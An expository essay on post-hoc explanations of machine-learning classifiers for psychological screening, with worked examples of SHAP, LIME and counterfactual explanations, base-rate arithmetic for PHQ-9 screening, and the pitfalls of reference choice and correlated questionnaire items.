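# Can post-hoc explanations justify machine-learning decisions in psychological screening and assessment?

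## Screening classifiers, explanations and justifications

Psychological screening quickly checks many people, most of them well, to find the few who need a full assessment. It is usually done with a short questionnaire. Researchers now also train classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones, to separate people who probably have a condition from people who probably do not. They have built them for depression, suicide risk, the early signs of psychosis and other conditions, using questionnaires, recorded interviews, medical records and phone data. Many of these programs combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to read directly, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the program's output produced afterwards by a separate method. Most often this is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share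 in one prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing these numbers.

People disagree about what post-hoc explanations are good for. Smrke and Klén (2026), in *AI with insight*, an editorial introducing eleven papers on the subject, expect explainable tools to help family doctors make informed decisions, though they call for larger samples and testing on outside data. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, argue that current post-hoc methods cannot give a clinician the reasons behind one patient's prediction. Before judging between these views, it helps to know what a screening result is and how often a good screening tool gives a wrong one.

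### Screening, cut-offs and criteria

Screening is a cheap first step that determines who gets a diagnostic interview, so a positive screen is not a diagnosis. To diagnose major depression, a clinician interviews the person, establishes which symptoms are present and how long they have lasted, and considers whether something else, such as an underactive thyroid or a drug, explains them better.

The standard example for depression is the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire. Its items match the nine symptoms of a major depressive episode listed in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the item on thoughts of death and self-harm. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

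That cut-off is a compromise, because a lower one catches more people with depression but also raises more false alarms. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew on 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression. The median score was 13 among those with the diagnosis and 3 among those without, but the two groups' scores overlapped. The best cut-off in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18. Half of the studies had 28 or fewer cases, so chance alone could shift their best cut-off considerably.

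"Best" here means best when checked against a criterion, which is the outcome or diagnosis that researchers compare an assessment with. Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues (2010), in *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, recruited 1,338 people in the waiting rooms of seven Dutch general practices and compared their questionnaires with the criterion, a standardised diagnostic interview. The questionnaire's measured accuracy depends on which interview is used. According to figures in *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 picks up 88% of cases when the criterion is a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer can probe and use judgement, but only 67% to 75% when it is a fully structured interview with fixed questions.

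A measure is reliable if the same person gets the same result from a second interviewer, or a week later. The criterion can itself be unreliable. Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo (2025) note in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* that repeated diagnoses of major depression in the DSM-5 field trials had a kappa of about 0.20 to 0.39. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

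Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a result, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for what. A PHQ-9 total of 14 is good evidence that someone has recently had many depressive symptoms, weaker evidence of major depression and, taken alone, hardly any evidence about which treatment would help. Writers on machine learning often use the word more narrowly. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin et al., 2023) describes a model as valid and reliable if its predicted risks match observed frequencies and it separates cases from non-cases, including on new data. A model could meet these important requirements and still predict who receives a diagnosis in the records when the clinic wanted to know who is depressed.

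A classifier takes a row of numbers for each person and outputs one number, usually between 0 and 1. A cut-off then determines whether the person is flagged. The classifier learns from training cases how to combine its inputs. Each case has a label based on some criterion, so any fault in the criterion carries over to the model. The inputs vary widely. Of the 20 depression studies that Trelles and colleagues reviewed, 45% used electronic health records, 30% clinical surveys and 15% recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Other researchers use the length of pauses in speech or how often a person writes "I".

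When the PHQ-9 itself flags someone, the total of her nine item scores, say 14, is a complete explanation. A model in which several hundred inputs interact has no such total, and a post-hoc explanation is an attempt to supply a substitute.

### A thousand people

Suppose that 1,000 people take a screen for depression and that 10% of them have it. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom the screen flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the screen does not flag. Suppose both are 85%, which is realistic. In *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) pooled individual participants' data from many studies. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports their result as 85% for both measures, at a cut-off of 10 and with semi-structured interviews as the reference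 standard.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The screen finds 85 of the 100 depressed people. It also flags 15% of the 900 others, which is 135 people. So of 220 flags, 85 are right, or 39%. With *p* for the share of people who have the condition, the general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

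The share of flagged people who are cases depends on the base rate, *p*, as much as on the quality of the screen. *Validation of screening tools for common mental health disorders* reports that 10.5% of methadone patients in Hanoi had major depression, and that the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92% at a cut-off of 5. Those figures are better than in the invented example, but only 58% of the people the PHQ-9 flagged were cases.

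When a condition is rarer, a much smaller share of flags is correct. If both rates stay at 85% but the condition affects one person in 100, a classifier screening 10,000 people makes 85 correct flags and 1,485 false ones, so about 5% of its flags are correct. Suicide is even rarer in most groups that anyone would screen. Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine learning for suicide and self-harm and concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first, according to PLOS's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025).

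A feature-attribution method can add an explanation to each of the 220 flags. It needs the trained model, the person's inputs and usually some reference data, but not the result of a diagnostic interview, which a newly screened person has not yet had. The method therefore works as readily for the 135 false alarms as for the 85 correct flags, and its output has the same form, with part of the score attributed to poor sleep, part to fatigue and part to loss of interest. If a person with depression and a night-shift nurse with a newborn but no depression have identical inputs, the model gives them the same score, and they get the same explanation apart from any random sampling in the method.

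The explanation is computed from the model and the inputs, so it adds no information about the person beyond what the inputs contain, and it cannot by itself raise the 39%. It can show a reader which inputs mattered, and the reader may know relevant facts that the inputs left out. A doctor who sees that poor sleep drove the score, and who knows about the newborn, has grounds to discount the flag. This seems to be the best case for explanations in screening. But it depends on the doctor's own knowledge, and it works only if the explanation correctly describes what drove the score.

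### Four questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why a classifier flagged a patient may want to know any of four things.

One question is which inputs raised or lowered the model's score for a patient, and by how much. This concerns the program, so an engineer can investigate it by changing inputs and watching the output, without knowing whether the patient is ill.

Another question is whether the score is valid, that is, whether a high number supports the conclusion that this person probably has depression. Answering it requires comparing scores with a sound criterion in people like the patient. Inspecting a single prediction cannot replace that comparison.

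Whether an explanation convinces a reader is a psychological question, because it depends on the reader's training and expectations as well as on the explanation. A psychiatrist may accept a list of factors that a statistician would reject.

Finally, whether it is right to act on the flag depends on the action. If 39% of flagged people are depressed, offering each of them an interview seems reasonable, but starting them all on medication does not, because most would be taking it for an illness they do not have. The decision also depends on the consequences of a mistake and the patient's wishes, and the model may not include either.

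A hypothetical case from McCradden and colleagues shows how an explanation can be accurate without justifying a decision. A patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts and asks for treatment. A model that ranks patients by urgency gives the patient a low score because their records contain an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer them back to outpatient care. An explanation naming the old diagnosis would correctly describe the computation, and some staff might well find it persuasive. McCradden and colleagues still consider the outcome an injustice, because staff gave the algorithm's output more weight than a direct request for help that called for a clinical evaluation.

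Researchers use two terms to separate the first and third of these matters. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. If a model has learned to use background hum from the microphones in one clinic, an explanation that reports the hum is faithful but will seem absurd to clinicians, while one that lists low mood and poor sleep is plausible but false. Researchers also measure the two differently. *Explainability in action* scores explanations of healthcare models on fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and other automatic measures, and leaves medical plausibility for clinicians to judge in later work.

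In some branches of medicine, an implausible explanation can at least alert people to an error. In McCradden and colleagues' example of a collapsed lung, anyone can see the error if the heat map meant to explain the diagnosis highlights the patient's shoulder. In mental health, plausibility is little help in catching mistakes, because explanations tend to name things that sound relevant to almost any patient. If a model predicts suicide risk and the explanation is "history of suicidality", every clinician will find it plausible, because such a history is a known risk factor. Yet there is no objective way to confirm that it contributes to this patient's present state.

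Authors in the field nonetheless pass quickly from explaining a model's decision to justifying it. *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* states that, with SHAP and LIME, a clinician can draw on medical reasoning to "legitimize the decision made by the model". That sentence goes from explaining a computation to endorsing a decision without showing that the score was valid or the decision sound. McCradden and colleagues cite research in which clinicians, too, tended to regard explanations as a way of justifying their own decisions.

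### Where the demand for reasons came from

People wanted medical programs to explain their conclusions long before SHAP. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. According to Joyce and colleagues, its developers said they wanted it to explain how and why it had reached a conclusion because physicians would not otherwise accept it. MYCIN applied explicit rules, so when a doctor asked "why?", it could display the rules it had just used. Because the explanation was the computation itself, there was little question of whether it was faithful.

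The developers of DIAGNO-II, a psychiatric diagnostic program from around 1970, compared a decision tree, which is a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, with two statistical methods. None of the three clearly performed better. They chose the tree because its data and steps corresponded to what clinicians know, and because they assumed that clinicians also diagnose by ruling conditions in and out one after another. Choosing the tree did not make the program less accurate, though developers today often believe that such a choice would.

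Later programs learned their own patterns from data, and the most flexible of them, deep neural networks, had no rules to display. Post-hoc methods produced explanations by running a second algorithm alongside the first, so an explanation could now differ from the computation it was supposed to describe. The demand for explanations changed little. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* still calls it crucial for trust that psychiatrists and patients understand why a model predicts mental illness, while conceding that wrong recommendations may mislead clinicians.

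### How often anyone has tested the explanations on people

The obvious way to test an explanation meant to help clinicians is to show it to them. Joyce and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for explainable AI in mental health from January 2018 to 12 April 2022 and found 15 original studies. Their table lists six studies that fully evaluated the explanations with respect to how people might use them, three that did so partially and six that did not. All six full evaluations were among the seven studies that used surveys and physiological measurements. Their text says that only three studies did such an evaluation, but that count comes in a passage about the eight brain-imaging studies, and the table marks all three as partial. Ten of the 15 studies also left the meaning of "explainable" to whichever method they had used, so a model counted as explained once someone had run SHAP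 or something similar on it.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for mental health since. Trelles and colleagues found SHAP in 70% of their 20 depression studies, but they compared methods and accuracy and did not count tests with readers. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) conducted a larger review across healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They searched five databases in May 2024 and examined 274 papers closely. Of these, 84 contained no study with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. The search terms favoured papers that mention users or evaluation, so the share of papers without such an evaluation is presumably higher in the wider literature. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained. SHAP was the most common method in them, and about half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants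 or fewer.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from all fields and could confirm a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%. The true share is surely higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user interview" and would have missed user studies described in other words. But they point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also criticized many of the evaluations they found. Some papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, which measures plausibility at most.

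## How SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are computed

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all come from running a trained classifier on altered versions of one person's inputs and comparing the scores. They differ in how they alter the inputs and summarise the results. SHAP and LIME are now standard enough that *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Psychologists* (Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers both, along with six other methods. Counterfactual explanations draw on law and philosophy as much as on computer science.

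The same invented patient can illustrate all three methods. Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no inputs, low mood and poor sleep, and returns a risk of depression. It flags anyone whose risk is 0.50 or more. The patient has both symptoms.

| Symptoms | Model's risk | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | No |
| Low mood only | 0.30 | No |
| Poor sleep only | 0.20 | No |
| Both (the patient) | 0.60 | Yes |

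Low mood alone adds 0.20 to a symptom-free person's risk, and poor sleep alone adds 0.10. If these effects simply added up, the patient's risk would be 0.40. The model returns 0.60, so having both symptoms together adds another 0.20. This extra effect is called an interaction, and it is why the methods give different numbers for this patient.

### SHAP divides a difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Each player's share is the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its output.

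SHAP needs the model, the patient's inputs and a reference to compare the patient with. Take the symptom-free person as the reference and turn her into the patient one symptom at a time. If low mood comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and poor sleep then raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. In the other order, poor sleep adds 0.10 and low mood then adds 0.40. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages them:

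$$\text{low mood} = \frac{0.20 + 0.40}{2} = 0.30 \qquad \text{poor sleep} = \frac{0.30 + 0.10}{2} = 0.20$$

The two numbers add up to 0.50, the whole difference in risk between the patient and the reference. Each number is the symptom's separate effect plus half of the interaction. A SHAP chart would start at the reference's risk of 0.10, add a bar of 0.30 for mood and a bar of 0.20 for sleep, and end at the patient's risk of 0.60.

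For *d* inputs, the general formula for the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any subset of *N* that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and all others have the reference's values. The bracketed difference is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Three inputs have six orderings, and each input comes first in two of them, so the effect of adding it to the empty set has a weight of one third.

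Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if someone averages two models, the shares for the new model are the averages of the old ones.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency, and "missingness" assigns zero to an absent input. "Consistency" means that if developers revise a model so that low mood adds at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, low mood's share cannot fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of their theorem that also includes a symmetry condition.

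These proofs are a large part of SHAP's appeal, but they apply only after someone has fixed *v*, which means deciding what counts as an absent input. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that there are so many ways to decide this, with such different results, that the uniqueness result is meaningless. That seems too strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing a given difference in model output among the inputs, although it doesn't determine which difference to divide.

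Exact calculation requires much more computation as inputs are added. Two symptoms make four combinations, the nine items of the PHQ-9 would make 512 if each were either present or absent, and 20 inputs make more than a million. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. When it is infeasible, software averages over a random sample of orderings instead. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP variant uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

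### The reference case

There is no mathematical reason to prefer the symptom-free person as the reference. Suppose the reference is someone who sleeps badly but whose mood is fine, with a risk of 0.20. She and the patient differ only in mood, so low mood gets the entire difference of 0.40 and poor sleep gets nothing. If the reference is another person with both symptoms, there is no difference to divide, and both shares are zero. Only the reference has changed, while the model, the patient and the prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in a model that multiplies two inputs. Each input gets half the difference when both are zero in the reference, but one input gets all of it when the reference differs from the case being explained only in that input. They regard both results as valid answers to different comparison questions.

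The reference is usually a group of people. The software takes rows from a background dataset, fills in the absent inputs from each row and averages the outputs. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that this gives the same result as computing the shares against each reference person separately and then averaging them. If half the people in the background have neither symptom and half have only poor sleep, low mood gets the average of 0.30 and 0.40, which is 0.35. Poor sleep gets the average of 0.20 and 0, which is 0.10. The chart now starts at 0.15, the average risk in the background, and still ends at 0.60. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates, so collecting more data will not make the explanations from two different backgrounds match.

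The choice of reference group can greatly change a Shapley value. Merrick and Taly describe a toy model that recommends hiring every man and no woman. One Shapley method compares a male applicant with a pool that is 90% male, where the average recommendation is 0.90, so it attributes 0.10 to his sex. Another gives men and women equal weight, which lowers the average to 0.50 and raises the attribution to 0.50. A reader who saw only the 0.10 might conclude that sex hardly mattered, though the model uses nothing else. Low mood could look just as minor if the reference group came from a clinic where nearly everyone has it.

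*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. A zero on a symptom item describes a real, healthy state, but no age or sex is neutral. Merrick and Taly advise first deciding what question the explanation should answer, then choosing a reference to suit it. A family doctor who wants to know why a patient stands out among the week's visitors needs a different reference from a psychiatrist who wants to know why she ranks above others on a waiting list.

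Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP instead gives absent inputs the values they tend to have among people who share the patient's other values. The two versions give different results when inputs are correlated, as mood and sleep usually are.

The explanation also depends on which output someone chooses to explain. The calculations so far divide the risk, but a clinician may care more about the flag, which is 1 for the patient and 0 for the other three cases. Dividing the flag in the same way gives each symptom 0.5, so low mood no longer contributes more than the other symptom. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (a rescaled probability that many models use internally) and its yes-or-no decision. They found that the explanations could differ in which feature mattered most, and even in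 whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

### LIME fits a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* "Local" means that the explanation has to describe the model only for inputs similar to one case, where even a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the prediction.

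LIME first describes the case as a list of components that are present, such as symptoms or words. It then makes many altered copies by switching off random selections of these components, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the components to the model's outputs, usually with a limit on how many components the sum may include, and the coefficients of that sum are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies.

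Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is the patient, *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *z′* is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. The first part of the expression is the squared error of the fit, with each copy weighted by its closeness π to the patient. *D* is the copy's distance from the patient, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises explanations that use too many components.

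With two symptoms there are only four possible cases, so no random sampling is necessary. Let the patient have a weight of 1, a case with one change 0.25 and a case with two changes 0.0625. The weighted sum that fits best is

$$g = -0.028 + 0.36 \times \text{low mood} + 0.26 \times \text{poor sleep}$$

| Case | Model's risk | Weight | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the patient) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.592 |
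| Low mood only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.332 |
| Poor sleep only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.232 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.0625 | −0.028 |

The fit is very close for the patient but poor for the symptom-free person, who gets an impossible negative risk. This happens because LIME gives very little weight to errors for the symptom-free person. The poor fit is also why the coefficients add up to 0.62 when the actual difference is 0.50. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) count this mismatch against LIME in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, their introduction for clinical researchers, because a reader cannot add up the coefficients to check that the list is complete.

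The coefficients also depend on σ. If all four cases have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.20. As the weight on altered cases shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.40 and 0.30, the amounts by which the risk falls when the patient loses one symptom. The weights chosen here are between these two extremes, so the coefficients, 0.36 and 0.26, are too.

If the patient's risk were 0.40, there would be no interaction between the inputs. A weighted sum would then fit all four cases perfectly, so the weights on the cases would not matter, and SHAP and LIME would both give 0.20 and 0.10. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove a similar result for the standard version of LIME for tabular data. When the model is a weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and LIME ignores inputs that the model does not use.

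Kernel SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, computes SHAP values with the same kind of fit but different weights, which no longer reflect closeness to the patient. The case with every input present and the case with every input absent have infinite weight, so the fit must pass exactly through 0.60 and 0.10. The two one-symptom cases have equal weight, and the coefficients come out at 0.30 and 0.20. For this patient, SHAP and LIME differ only because they weight the four cases differently.

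Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees. They trained it on a public heart-disease dataset of 1,189 records. For one patient with a low predicted risk, the largest negative SHAP value was −0.15, for the type of chest pain. The LIME coefficient for chest pain type was only −0.02, and the largest negative one was −0.13, for having no chest pain during exercise. Both methods assigned a large positive value to the same electrocardiogram finding.

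### Counterfactuals look for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation changes the values of some inputs and reports the score that would have resulted if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The explanation does not assign each input a share of the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

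The computation needs the model, the patient's inputs, a target score *y′* and a way to measure the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered case *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the patient. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values for an input typically are from the median. Dividing by it lets an input that varies widely change more for the same penalty. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours solutions that change only a few inputs.

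A counterfactual depends on the distance measure, just as SHAP values depend on the reference. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades and searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a college grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the measure above, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

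They also trained a network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, and asked what would bring a woman's risk to 0.5. For one woman, the explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Another woman's counterfactual changed both her glucose and her insulin.

For the patient with low mood and poor sleep, no combination of symptoms gives a risk of exactly 0.50, so we look for the smallest change that brings her below it. The formula's distance measure divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a symptom that most people lack, so it is simpler to count changes. Her risk would be 0.20 without low mood and 0.30 without poor sleep, so either change would remove the flag. Removing both symptoms would also remove it, but that is one more change than necessary.

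There are therefore two equally small counterfactuals, and reporting only one would mislead. Ties like this must be common with questionnaires. Someone with a PHQ-9 total of 14 and a cut-off of 10 would avoid the flag by scoring five points lower, and many different combinations of lower item scores would produce that drop. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by which inputs a person could change.

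Counterfactual explanations were designed more for the person affected by a decision than for the engineer. They can help someone understand a decision, dispute it or get a different one next time. If someone mistakenly recorded poor sleep that the patient never reported, the counterfactual shows her that correcting this one entry would remove the flag. The method treats mood and sleep as if each could change alone, and does not need a theory of how they affect each other.

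### Three correct answers

For this patient, SHAP assigns the two symptoms values of 0.30 and 0.20, and LIME assigns them 0.36 and 0.26. The counterfactual explanation is that removing either symptom would lift the flag. All three explanations are correct. SHAP divides the difference in risk between a symptom-free person and the patient among her symptoms. LIME describes how steeply the model's predicted risk changes with each symptom for inputs close to the patient's. The counterfactual gives the smallest change that would stop the model from flagging her.

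The three methods respond to different changes in the set-up. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, removing low mood lifts the flag, but removing poor sleep no longer does, because the risk would still be 0.30. The SHAP and LIME numbers stay the same because neither calculation uses the threshold. Changing the reference to a poor sleeper affects only the SHAP numbers, and changing σ affects only the LIME numbers.

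SHAP ranks mood above sleep, while the counterfactuals treat them alike. These results are compatible, because a symptom can account for more of the risk without being any more necessary for the flag. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers a way to test this. An input's value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that the decision holds however the other inputs vary. For this patient, both symptoms are necessary and neither is sufficient, which the SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.20 do not show.

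### When the inputs are words

Developers have to turn a transcript into a list of inputs. The older way is to count words. A common version, TF-IDF, gives each word a number that rises with its frequency in the text and falls if the word is common in all texts. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), which compares programs that classify the sentiment of texts, calculates a word's SHAP value in the simplest model by multiplying its TF-IDF number by the model's coefficient for it. This amounts to using a text without the word as the reference.

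Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. SHAP gives each token a value by hiding some tokens, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Developers then combine the values of a word's tokens into one value for the word, as in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), which concerns screening for cognitive impairment from speech. LIME usually deletes whole words and measures how the classifier's confidence changes, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes.

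SHAP can also be applied to text that a language model has rewritten. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for psychosis risk from 943 transcripts of a clinical interview that covers 15 groups of symptoms in a fixed order. Their program divides each transcript by symptom group, and a language model rewrites each segment as a third-person summary. BERT, a smaller language model, classifies the summaries, and the transcript receives the majority result. SHAP assigns values to the words in the summaries, and the program averages these values for each symptom group and plots each average as a bar. The bar for a symptom group is therefore based on the language model's wording of what the patient said.

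### What a SHAP bar means

Suppose the patient's chart shows a bar of 0.30 beside low mood. This means that low mood adds 0.30 to her risk relative to the reference's, averaged over the orders in which the symptoms could be added. The number has no definite meaning without the reference, so a chart that omits the reference is incomplete.

A symptom's bar can differ from the amount by which the risk would fall if the symptom were gone, even when that risk is only the model's estimate. Without low mood the model's risk falls by 0.40, and without poor sleep it falls by 0.30, although the bar for poor sleep is only 0.20. Sarpong and Commey report finding published papers that read the bar as this kind of effect, along with claims that an input caused the prediction or mattered more for the underlying phenomenon. None of these conclusions follows without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

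The bar also doesn't show what caused the illness. A model can use anything that tends to accompany depression. Poor sleep, for example, may come before depression, result from it or have nothing to do with it, as when someone has a newborn. Low mood is one of the symptoms that define depression, so it would be odd to call it a cause.

The length of the bar does not measure severity either. This model records low mood only as yes or no, so slightly low mood and despair produce the same bar. Even with a graded input, the length would depend on whom the patient is compared with. The same low mood contributes 0.30 when she is compared with a symptom-free person, 0.40 with a poor sleeper, and nothing with someone who has both symptoms.

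Finally, the bar for poor sleep does not show that sleep should be a treatment target. If treatment cured her insomnia and her mood stayed low, the model would return 0.30 and the flag would disappear. Whether she would be less depressed depends on how the treatment affects people like her, and the calculation used no information about treatment.

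## When an explanation misdescribes the model

A doctor can misread an accurate SHAP value by assuming that a feature with a large value is a good target for treatment. But a SHAP value can also misdescribe the model, or reflect something else, such as which answers patients tend to give together. Correlated inputs are a common cause, and questionnaire answers are nearly always correlated.

### Correlated items

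Questionnaire designers write several items about the same condition because a total of overlapping answers is more reliable than a single answer. People who report low mood therefore tend to report loss of interest too.

Suppose a form has item M, about low mood, and item A, about loss of interest. A model uses only M, returning 1 for anyone who endorses it and 0 for everyone else. Half of all people endorse M, half endorse A, and the two answers agree for 90% of people. A patient endorses both. The model returns 1 for her and 0.5 on average, so her SHAP values must sum to 0.5.

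To divide it, SHAP needs the model's average output when A has the patient's value and M is unknown. Software can draw values of M from the whole population, as if the items were independent, which gives an average of 0.5. Or it can account for the correlation by drawing only from people who also endorse A. Since 90% of them endorse M, the average is then 0.9.

| Items with the patient's values | Output, independent filling | Output, filling from the correlation |
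|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| M only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\text{independent:}\quad M = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{2} = 0.5, \qquad A = \frac{0 + 0}{2} = 0$$

$$\text{from the correlation:}\quad M = \frac{0.5 + 0.1}{2} = 0.3, \qquad A = \frac{0.4 + 0}{2} = 0.2$$

Independent filling describes this model correctly. Filling from the correlation, known as conditional SHAP, gives A 40% of the credit although the model doesn't use it. A gets 0.2 because patients' answers are correlated, so knowing only that the patient had lost interest would help someone predict the model's output. A reader of the chart would instead think that the model uses A.

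The most widely used SHAP software fills in answers independently (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). This runs the model on unrealistic people. Only 10% of people who endorse M deny A, but when the software keeps M and fills in A independently, 50% of the copies deny A. With nine correlated items, many copies would have combinations of answers that hardly any patient gives. The training data contained few such cases, so the model's outputs for them may make little sense, and SHAP averages those outputs into the explanation for a real patient.

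Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, simulated correlated inputs on a larger scale, using datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods. The rank correlation was close to 1 when the inputs were independent. It typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the median correlation between inputs was only about 0.20, and it was negative in some of the 500 runs.

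However, they compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with the trained model. A random forest may rely on several correlated inputs, and an explanation that shows this is faithful to the forest even though it is wrong about the formula. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against reading a chart as a list of what really predicts the outcome than against reading it as a description of the model.

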